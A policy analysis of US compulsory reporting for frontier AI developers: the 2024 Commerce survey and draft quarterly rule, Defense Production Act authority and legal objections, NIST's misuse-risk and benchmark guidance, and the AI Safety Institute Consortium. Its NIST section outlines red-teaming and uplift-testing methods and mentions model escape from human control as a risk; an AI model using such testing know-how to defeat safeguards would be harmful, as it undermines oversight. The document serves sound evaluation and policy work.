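
### The survey of January 2024

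On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

Very little else about the survey is public. The bureau later referred to companies that had completed it, so at least some replied. It did not disclose which companies or how many, what tests they reported, whether any result alarmed officials, or whether anyone refused to answer. Developers publish some test results in the "system cards" they release with new models, but a reader can't tell how these compare with what the government received.

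In its draft rule of September 2024, nearly eight months after the survey, the bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were over the thresholds for models and clusters. It had already questioned the leading developers, so it should have been able to tell whether the number was zero. It may have kept the range wide to avoid revealing what companies had told it in confidence. Or the survey may have left it unsure, which would be a poor sign for a system meant to keep the government informed.

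### The proposal for quarterly reports

A single survey could not keep the bureau's information current for long. On September 11, 2024, the bureau published a draft rule that would have replaced the survey with regular reporting.

Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, had acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with questions on the order's subjects, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to fix them. It would have seven days to respond to requests for clarification, though it could ask for more time. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

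The draft applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, including their foreign branches, and to anybody located in the United States. Universities counted as companies. It also settled some of the questions that the order had left open:

| Question | The 2023 order | The 2024 draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| What is training? | No definition | Any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning |
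| How do companies count operations? | No method | One multiplication plus one addition makes two operations |
| Must a cluster be in one data center? | Yes | No |
| How fast must its network be? | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| What about biology models? | Threshold of 10^23 operations | A separate survey |
| Which red-team results? | Eventually, those from tests based on NIST's guidance | Those from "relevant" tests |

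The last change would have closed the gap for companies that tested by their own methods. The bureau also went against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining. But the trigger was a single "training run", and the draft doesn't make clear whether pretraining and the fine-tuning that follows are one run or two.

The bureau also added a category of questions about any other information relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security risks. It attributed this category to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, which contains no such item. That may not have mattered legally, since section 705 of the Defense Production Act is broad enough to support the questions on its own.

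The paperwork would have been light. The bureau estimated that it would take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of work for one person. The bureau noted that all the companies were well-resourced technology firms.

The draft rule set no standards for safety or reliability, so a company could report that its model had done badly on every test and still comply fully. In announcing the draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security had called the reported information vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposed expanding the quarterly reports to give a more valid picture of red-teaming results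 and safety practices. It also proposed a confidential channel for company employees, who might know what a report had left out, and a registry of chips to help find large clusters.

The bureau took comments until October 11, 2024, and never issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as not finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order, removing the instruction that had led to the draft rule.

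### One company's filings

An imaginary American developer decides in February 2024 to train a large model. Training starts on May 1 and uses 1.3 × 10^24 operations a day. The run passes 10^26 operations after 77 days, on July 17, and ends on August 9 at 1.3 × 10^26. If the cluster runs at 40% of its peak speed, that peak is about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second. This is well under the cluster threshold, so the developer has to report only the model.

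The order covered planned training, so the developer came within it in February, when it made its decision, and July 17 matters less than one might expect. A lawyer might have advised waiting, because the interim threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. But the order's demand for information on planned activities would make little sense if companies could wait until they had finished.

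It is less clear how the developer was supposed to file, since it made its decision after the bureau had sent out the January survey. If it had received the survey, it might reasonably have sent an update. Otherwise, it had no published form or due date, and could have written to the Commerce Department on its own initiative or waited to hear from the bureau.

The draft rule would have given it a calendar. The table shows how that would have worked if the rule had already been in force, assuming that the bureau sends its questions a week after each notification:

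| Date | At the company | Due under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2024 | Run planned for May | First notification |
| May 22 | Training under way | Answers to the bureau's questions |
| July 15 | Run two days short of 10^26 | Second notification |
| August 9 | Training ends | Nothing |
| August 21 | Red-teaming under way | Answers, with any results so far |
| September 16 | Red-teaming finished, model released | Nothing |
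| October 15 | Model on sale | Third notification, covering the finished run |
| November 21 | Model on sale | Answers, with the full red-team results |
| January 15, 2025 to July 15, 2026 | No further large runs | Seven quarterly confirmations |

The government would have had two weeks' useful warning before the run started, but it would have received the full test results more than nine weeks after the public got the model. Results from earlier rounds of testing might have reached the bureau in August, and officials could have asked for more, but neither the order nor the draft tied reports to a model's release. This was a serious weakness because the government wanted to know about dangerous abilities before release. Fixing it would have required a deadline based on the release date rather than a longer form.

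### How binding the duty was

The order directed the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies. It cited the Defense Production Act, which includes a power to demand information that suits a reporting requirement. The order itself did not oblige companies to report, but the survey of January 26, 2024, did so for the companies that received it. Requiring reports from other companies, or regular reports from any company, would have taken a final rule, which the department never issued.

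Refusing to report could have been a crime under section 705, which punishes willful failure to supply required information with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of training a model that large, but executives tend to take the risk of prison seriously. The government can also issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Companies have a technical defense under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which bars penalties for ignoring a government questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. The bureau planned to use a number it already held for industrial surveys for the quarterly reports. There is no public record of a prosecution over the AI reports.

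The duty to report was therefore binding, in the sense used here, on a company that received the survey. It was also easy to undo. Trump ended the order's reporting requirement with his signature, but he left section 705 unchanged, so a later administration could survey AI developers again without a new law from Congress. The bureau still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement of a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what was holding back 3D printing for defense.

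That option is available only while the Act is in force, and most of the Act's provisions expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has reauthorized the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, but it let those provisions lapse on September 30, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few permanent provisions, but section 705 is not among them, so for several weeks that autumn the government could not use the Act to compel new AI reports. Agencies also could not issue new defense contracts that took priority over a company's other work, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

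Congress has since extended the Act for short periods. A law of November 2025 revived it until January 30, 2026, and the annual defense authorization act, passed in December, extended it to September 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). One sentence in a stopgap spending bill then extended it to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on September 2 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026).

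In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to advance H.R. 7688, a longer extension that would renew the Act until September 30, 2031. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would also increase information-gathering under the Act, but the new reports would come from federal agencies and cover their own plans for using it.

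## Judging the objections to compulsory reporting

Opposition to the reporting duty began before the first survey went out. In January 2024, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were already attacking Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to compel reports, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Trump revoked the order a year later, so the opponents got what they wanted without having to prove their case in court. Some of their arguments were good, but others concerned duties that the order did not contain.

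### Who objected

On March 21, 2024, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the order. Its chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, called this use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Three of the four witnesses came from free-market groups (the R Street Institute, the Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute) and broadly agreed with her. The fourth, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, defended the order, as did the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly. Twenty state attorneys general had made the legal complaint in a letter the month before. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, the Act lets a president order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a technology.

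In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to explain its part in drafting the order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). His complaint was about who had influence at the White House, which has no bearing on whether Commerce could demand reports.

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the whole order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* quotes the pledge, which doesn't mention reports, tests or the Defense Production Act.

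Trade associations were much milder when they commented on the draft rule that October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the Commerce Department had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) supported the bureau's efforts but wanted reports once or twice a year, with safeguards. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) supported the order's vision and recognized the bureau's expertise, but worried about the work quarterly reports would cause.

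The largest developers said little publicly about the reporting duty. None is known to have endorsed it in its own name or refused to comply. Connolly reminded the hearing that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had made safety commitments to the White House, but a company can promise to test its models and still dislike a legal duty to report on them. The trade groups' comments are the closest evidence of the developers' views, since CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Those comments suggest that much of the industry could accept reporting but wanted to do less of it.

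### Whether a production statute covers software

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, gave the fullest version of the legal case at the hearing. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the Act exists to spur defense production in emergencies. He saw no emergency and no shortage of AI, and said Biden was not buying AI or paying anyone to make more of it. If anything, he argued, new requirements for the largest models would discourage production. He accepted that section 705, the Act's information power, was the most likely basis for the reporting duty, but said the government mostly used it to find out where production needed to expand.

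The main scholarly reply is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), which calls the production and emergency arguments "legally dubious". Section 705 does not require an emergency, and Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defense several times. Bullock and colleagues add that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as machining the parts. When the bureau surveyed suppliers of the C-17, a military transport plane, in 2018, its report devoted more than ten pages to their spending on physical and cyber security.

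At the hearing, Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Chilson and Adam Thierer of R Street said they knew of no earlier case. But there had been dozens of such surveys, and Chilson's own written testimony mentions them. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells survey recipients that it has completed more than 60 since 1986. Its *Industrial Base Assessments* lists one from 2020 on software in infrastructure networks. In a 2025 notice, the Bureau expected 28,000 respondents to spend 8 to 14 hours each on compulsory answers.

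Commerce had surveyed the AI industry before. For its 1994 *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, it sent out a questionnaire and learned that the AI vendors who replied had together lost about $11 million over four years. The precedent is imperfect because the assessment cites two defense authorization acts, not section 705, as its authority, and it covered research, sales and uses rather than what a model might help a terrorist do.

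The comparison with earlier surveys is weakest on duration. Each of those surveys covered a single point in time, while Biden wanted information "on an ongoing basis", and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model." Bullock and colleagues concede that this was unusual, especially in peacetime. They quote President George H. W. Bush, who complained in 1992 that collecting industrial data this way in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His remark has no legal force, and section 705 does let the government require companies to report and keep records, which seems to allow a continuing duty. Still, the one-time survey of January 2024 had a stronger legal basis than a quarterly rule with no end date.

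Ashley Mehra, then a Yale law student, made a narrower objection in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), written for the Mercatus Center. She accepts that section 705 gives the president wide discretion but argues that the information collected must serve the Act's purposes. She relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus" between one of President Clinton's orders and the purchasing statute it was based on. She says Biden's order rests on vague worries about ethics, bias and lost jobs.

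This is a better argument than the one about emergencies, but Mehra takes those worries from the order's opening sections. The reporting section's own stated aim was safe and reliable AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure", which the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* quotes with approval. The section's questions about biological weapons and hacking fit that aim.

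Commerce wrote the draft in the Federal Register as an amendment to its existing rules on industrial surveys, which helped its case more than its announcement did. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce proposes rule to collect frontier AI and computing cluster data* reports that Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler, announcing the draft, spoke of "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". That sounds more like watching a technology than checking on suppliers, and a challenger would surely have quoted it.

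### The major-questions argument

Chilson also argued that Congress was considering dozens of AI bills and that the president could not skip ahead of it. Connolly replied that none of the bills had become law and that when one branch of government fails to act, the others have to. This is a weak legal argument, because inaction by Congress did not give Truman the authority to seize the steel mills. Representative William Timmons, a Republican, made much the same point at the hearing. A better answer available to Commerce was that Congress had acted in 1950 by granting the power to demand information.

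The dispute is then over how broadly to read an old grant of power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts doubt that Congress would use broad or vague wording to delegate a decision of great economic and political significance. Mehra cites the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court said that courts should "hesitate before concluding that Congress meant to confer such authority."

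Economic significance would have been hard to show. Mehra gives no figure for the cost and cites instead the work of preparing disclosures and possible delays in releasing products. The bureau's ordinary industrial surveys take about 308,000 hours a year, over 60 times its estimate for the AI reports. Companies also did not have to wait for the bureau's approval before releasing a model. Political significance is easier to argue, since legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. A court might also have weighed the importance of the AI industry rather than the cost of filling in the forms.

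In January 2025, Mehra wrote that it was "not inconceivable" for courts to apply the doctrine to executive orders. The Supreme Court has since used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*), so a president can't count on being exempt. But demanding information is a much smaller exercise of power than taxing imports.

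Mehra also makes a concession that considerably weakens the objection. She writes that courts give presidents more room in foreign affairs and national security, so Trump could probably order AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Several of Biden's questions were about that sort of danger. She would even accept an order requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is more than Biden demanded. She objects largely to how Biden's order was justified, and a better-drafted order might have met that objection.

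### Trade secrets and a list of targets

Mace asked the witnesses whether they could trust Commerce with the "crown jewel secrets" of AI companies, given that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. Thierer and Chilson said no, and Turner Lee said yes. Mace also cited a warning from John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would give foreign spies and saboteurs a target list.

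Companies did not have to hand over their weights or code. The bureau tells survey recipients that it publishes answers only in aggregate and that the answers are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. That is a fair reply to a company worried about competitors or journalists seeing its answers.

Keeping the reports confidential does not address a company's worry about hackers, because a file describing how each leading developer protects its weights would be valuable to a thief. This was the strongest practical objection, and the order's defenders at the hearing had little to say about it. It does not show that the government should have asked for nothing, since Commerce could have requested less detail about security or kept the answers on a classified network.

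Mace also asked whether developers should have to give the government test data on politics or religion, and Thierer feared that officials would use such results to pressure companies over speech. None of the order's four interim subjects was political, but the draft rule added a category for anything else relevant to safety and reliability, which was broad enough to give the fear some basis.

### Small developers, open models and moving abroad

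The attorneys general predicted that federal supervision would discourage development and "further entrench large incumbents". Chilson thought some companies might deliberately keep their models under the threshold. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, Omaar (2024) criticized any use of computing thresholds.

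In 2024 the burden fell almost entirely on incumbents, because few others could afford a training run over the threshold. Chilson himself told the hearing that no existing model was thought to have reached the threshold. The objection would have grown stronger as computing became cheaper, unless Commerce raised the threshold.

The order required developers to report who possessed their models' weights, but developers who publish their weights cannot list everyone who has downloaded them. They could presumably have answered that anyone might have a copy, because the order did not forbid publication. Chilson fairly called the order's application to open-source software unclear. This uncertainty had little practical effect while even Meta's largest open model was well under the threshold.

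Timmons asked whether companies could move their development overseas, and Chilson said they "absolutely could". But the draft rule covered the foreign branches of American companies, so moving a data center abroad would not have been enough to avoid it. A company would have had to stop being American, which is a big change to make to avoid fairly light paperwork.

The trade associations' request for fewer reports was more realistic. Because the draft covered companies' plans for the next six months, reports every six months would still have caught most large training runs before release. But with only one report a year, a company could plan a run and release the model between reports, unless the bureau also asked companies to report plans further ahead.

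Some supporters of compulsory reporting wanted to add sources of information rather than reduce the number of reports. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and outside parties. This would have helped with a gap in the order, which let a company that had run no tests report no test results.

### Reporting as a step toward licensing

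Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told the hearing that the order moved the country toward a system in which innovators must ask permission, and that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming. Neither claim was true of the reporting duty.

The fear that compulsory reporting might lead to licensing was reasonable. Bullock and colleagues examined which existing laws could support a system for tracking and licensing frontier models, and they placed the Defense Production Act first. They concluded that a complete system would need Congress, but they also described how a president might attempt partial licensing under Title I of the Act, by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met Commerce's conditions. They called this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, because no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War.

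On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, which contains the Act's stronger powers. He notes that Biden's reporting duty made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. The critics of 2024 were right that a precedent can outlast the administration that set it, but they did not predict that a Republican administration would use this one to try to remove a developer's restrictions.

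The reports have not led to licensing. The June 2026 order disclaims licensing, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes, and Commerce could have sent Anthropic its letter that month even if no company had ever filed a report.

### What a court might have settled

Nobody had sued over the reporting duty by July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, and no suit is known from the six months before Trump revoked the order. The lack of lawsuits is poor evidence that the duty was lawful. The companies with the clearest right to sue had received a survey that cost little to answer. Ignoring it was a crime, and the department that sent it also controlled their exports. The states had no reports to file, so they would have struggled to show that the duty harmed them. The bureau never issued a final rule for anyone to challenge.

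Without a ruling, it is unclear whether section 705 can support a permanent reporting system or only occasional surveys, and whether information about the dangers of a commercial product counts as information about national defense. More important for testing, section 705 also lets the government inspect a company's "premises, or property". A bold administration might argue that a model is property and that testing it counts as inspecting it. No court has considered this argument, and testing would be a much larger demand than a questionnaire.

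### Objecting to the statute or to testing

Many critics of the duty accepted some other federal role:

| Critic | Main objection to the duty | What the critic would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Utah Attorney General and 19 others | The Act does not authorize it | Rules made with Congress and the states |
| Chilson | The Act does not authorize it, and it burdens developers | Federal management of the government's own AI, and action against specific harms |
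| Mehra | Its link to national defense is too weak | Disclosure or evaluation aimed at foreign threats |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Quarterly reports are too frequent | Annual reports |

Others objected to the Act itself. Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024) told Congress in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, a letter for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, that the Act lacked checks and transparency and that presidents had abused it, especially during the pandemic. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union urged Congress to consider reforms before renewing the Act. Someone could agree with both groups and still want the government to test every frontier model under a new law.

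Some Republicans in Congress did want more federal oversight. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, in a letter proposing federal oversight of the most extreme risks from frontier models (Office of Senator Reed, 2024). The letter cited Biden's order for its attention to weapons and cyberattacks.

By 2026, free-market writers, including Frazier, who worked at the same institute as Chilson, were also separating the two questions. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted that the Act could force a company to submit a model for vetting. Yet they proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with their most capable models before general release, partly because they thought cooperation was the most likely way to keep a compulsory system from replacing the voluntary one.

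## Writing the testing guidance with industry

Red-team results are hard to compare unless developers agree on what counts as a good test. Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the 2023 order required the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST, to write guidelines to help developers red-team their models, especially dual-use foundation models. It exempted AI inside national security systems. The order's reporting requirement would rely on these guidelines.

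The main result was NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), better known as NIST AI 800-1. NIST published the first draft on July 26, 2024, the last day of the order's 270-day deadline. NIST says it released Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system's performance, on the same day.

### How a developer would follow NIST AI 800-1

The guidance covers misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. It leaves out bias and false answers. A model that escaped human control without anyone's help would also fall outside it, although escape from control was one of the three dangers in the 2023 order.

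NIST set seven objectives: anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk of misuse, control that risk before release, respond to misuse after release, and be open about the process. Each objective has practices, and each practice has recommendations and examples of records to keep.

Suppose a developer is planning a model that may be good at biology. Before training it, the developer writes a "threat profile" describing a possible attacker and the steps from using the model to causing harm. The attacker might be someone with no scientific training who wants to release a known pathogen. The developer estimates how much harm this person could do and forecasts the model's abilities from those of similar models already in use.

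Developers can begin with a cheap test, such as biology questions much easier than making a pathogen. If the model fails, the developer has good grounds for stopping there. If it passes, the developer moves on to a slower and more precise test, because answering questions is much easier than growing anything in a laboratory and the model may still be harmless. Starting with the cheap test therefore saves money only while models still fail it. One option for the slower test, given in the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is an "uplift study". Novices might do laboratory work with the model's help, using a safe organism that resembles the dangerous one, while testers measure how well they do.

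NIST also advised testers to get the best performance they can out of a model by improving prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning it. An attacker may have more time than the testers had, and the testers should allow for that when they interpret a low score.

Red-teaming the safeguards is a separate exercise. The red team needs a specific goal and an incentive to reach it. It should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and NIST suggested protecting its members from legal liability. Nobody can ask a red team to make a real weapon, so it may have to work on a stand-in task. That task should be at least as easy as the real one, because otherwise the team's failure would be weak evidence that an attacker would fail.

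If the team succeeds, the developer can add safeguards and test again, or delay or narrow the release. NIST also suggested leaving a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning about a model after it comes out.

Neither draft sets a passing score. The developer decides how much risk to accept, so two companies could follow every recommendation, get the same results and make opposite decisions about release. NIST also warned that methods for testing safeguards were still at an early stage, and that some developers lacked the experts or closely guarded information needed to test models for weapons risks.

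### What changed in the second draft

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST published the second draft on January 15, 2025, adding appendices on measuring risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on hacking. The biological appendix suggests separate profiles for an organized violent group, a single person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. NIST also added advice for cloud providers, app stores and others who handle models.

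Some recommendations to developers became looser, which NIST's summary of the changes does not mention:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to expected abilities, considering the organization's risk tolerance |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts independent of the developer | Consider independence along with expertise and other factors |
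| Release | Only where misuse risk is adequately managed; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | Choose an appropriate strategy; if risk isn't adequately managed, consider modifying or delaying |
| Shelf life of red-team results | State the period they apply to | Consider what may become public about getting around safeguards |

At least one recommendation became stricter. The first draft recommended that the systems being tested be "reasonably optimized" for the task, while the second told testers to maximize performance. Both drafts advised developers to adjust or halt work on a dangerous model that they couldn't protect from theft.

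NIST also put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what attackers can already do. If a novice can get the same help from a library or an older chatbot, a new model that offers it adds little risk. This is a sensible way to avoid treating every alarming answer as a catastrophe. But a developer can also compare its model with one a rival released last month, so the total danger could grow a little with each release without any developer being held responsible for it.

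Groups with different aims were pleased with the revision. The AI Alliance, an industry-backed group, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines. SIIA, the software trade association, had asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST instead added a footnote conceding that some objectives might be hard to achieve fully. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had asked for more on systems of several interacting models, where misuse can spread from one model to the next.

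Five days after the second draft came out, Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it. The comment period closed on March 15, 2025, and no final version is known. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the AI Safety Institute's web page for such documents, lists only the second draft.

### Guidance on benchmarks

NIST's next guidance on testing models was narrower and covered automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. CAISI published a draft of this guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing what to measure, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff who test models.

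Most of these evaluations fall under the inexpensive first step in NIST AI 800-1. CAISI acknowledged that these evaluations could not meet every objective and said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds later. For red-teaming, the subject of the 2023 instruction, the most official guidance is still the unfinished draft of January 2025.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, objected that accuracy alone is not enough and that the draft neglected reliability. Two AI agents might both succeed 80% of the time, but one might fail the same tasks on every attempt while the other fails unpredictably, and anyone relying on them would want to know which. Civil rights groups were broadly supportive. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised the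 attempt to make evaluations valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to expand it.

NIST AI 800-3, a companion report from February 2026, covers how much confidence to place in a benchmark score. NIST analyzed the results of 22 frontier models on three well-known benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for differences in question difficulty. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques do. That precision matters most when a score is close to a threshold.

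No final version of NIST AI 800-2 is known either, but evaluators abroad already cite the draft. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, refers readers to the draft for advice on testing agents (NAAIMES, 2026). CAISI hosted members of the network in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, NIST reported.

NIST (2026) opened another draft, NIST AI 200-2, for comment in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations to build their own assessments instead of relying on a standard test.

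### The Consortium

In November 2023, NIST published a Federal Register notice inviting outside organizations to help with this work. It launched the resulting group, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, in February 2024. The more than 200 original members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments. Membership cost $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat.

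Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint work with outside partners but can't pay them. NIST told prospective members in slides that everyone would sign the same agreement. Members could contribute expertise, products, data or models, so a developer could join without submitting a model for testing. NIST negotiated access to models separately with individual developers.

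The Consortium had five working groups, on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. NIST planned for members to help align guidance on capability evaluation and red-teaming, and to help set up test environments.

Members met in person for the first time on December 7, 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then there were more than 290 of them, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. They presented three main pieces of work:

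- On risk management, a template that organizations could use to report voluntarily on how they handle the risks of generative AI.
- On capability evaluation, findings about how to assess whether models help with chemical and biological weapons, covering threat modeling and test methods.
- On safeguards, an assessment of the difficulties in preventing misuse of models that companies offer as a service.

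NIST's account of the meeting mentions no finished red-teaming guide and no product on synthetic content. The volunteers' output is respectable for ten months' work, but most of it describes problems in testing rather than tests a developer could run. Some of the findings may have gone into the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, which came out five weeks later with a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

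Industry lobbying suggests that companies valued the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reports that groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others pressed Congress to fund it and make it permanent. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, praised the members for "selflessly working with one another", but this is weaker evidence because she was speaking about her own agency's project.

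### A new agreement and a new name

In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had changed the agreement. According to the story, reprinted in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed any mention of tools for labeling synthetic content or tracing where content came from.

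The reported deletions affected research on fairness and misinformation more directly than tests for weapons or hacking risks. Smith (2025) argued in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* that bias is a measurable fault in a product. Her team at Berkeley had found that ChatGPT was worse at understanding prompts in less standard varieties of English and answered them with more demeaning content. Whitford (2025) described the strain on NIST's reputation for staying out of politics in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*. A testing body needs that reputation because a company that dislikes a result will look for a political motive behind it.

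On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and turned it toward measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. It now has six task groups:

- Draft standards for testing and evaluation
- Annotation for assessing AI's risks and impacts
- Evaluation and measurement methods
- Bias and other limitations of generative AI, with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm
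- Documentation templates
- Chemical and biological security, a group that NIST is restarting

None of the groups names red-teaming as its subject. FedScoop saw the new mission as continuing a trend away from safety, which fairly describes the name and stated aims, though the restarted group does work on one of the gravest dangers. By October 2026, after Trump had replaced the government's term for AI, NIST described the Consortium's purpose as building "a measurement science for super intelligence".

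NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, said that activities would "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests there had been a lull. The amended agreement limits members' public statements about the Consortium to one prescribed statement, and NIST wants to review their op-eds before publication. A member who thought the work was going badly would have trouble saying so publicly, so the members' silence is poor evidence that they are content.

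Outsiders may see even less of any work on national security. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, NIST alone would decide who joins separate research groups on that subject under the 2026 notice, and extra security rules would apply.

### Whether companies shape their own tests

Developers helped write guidance on how to judge their own models, and they have an interest in tests that their models pass and their existing staff can run. Between drafts of NIST AI 800-1, NIST stopped treating independence from the developer as a requirement of a good red team and made it one factor among several. The change fits that interest well, since it helps companies that would rather use their own employees, but it also helps small developers that can't afford outsiders. NIST did not say in its summary who asked for the change.

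Before he became vice president, JD Vance raised a related concern. He said at a Senate hearing that too much regulation would help only established companies. Voluntary guidance and a $1,000 fee do little harm to small companies. The objection would be much stronger if a law required everyone to follow methods that only large developers could afford.

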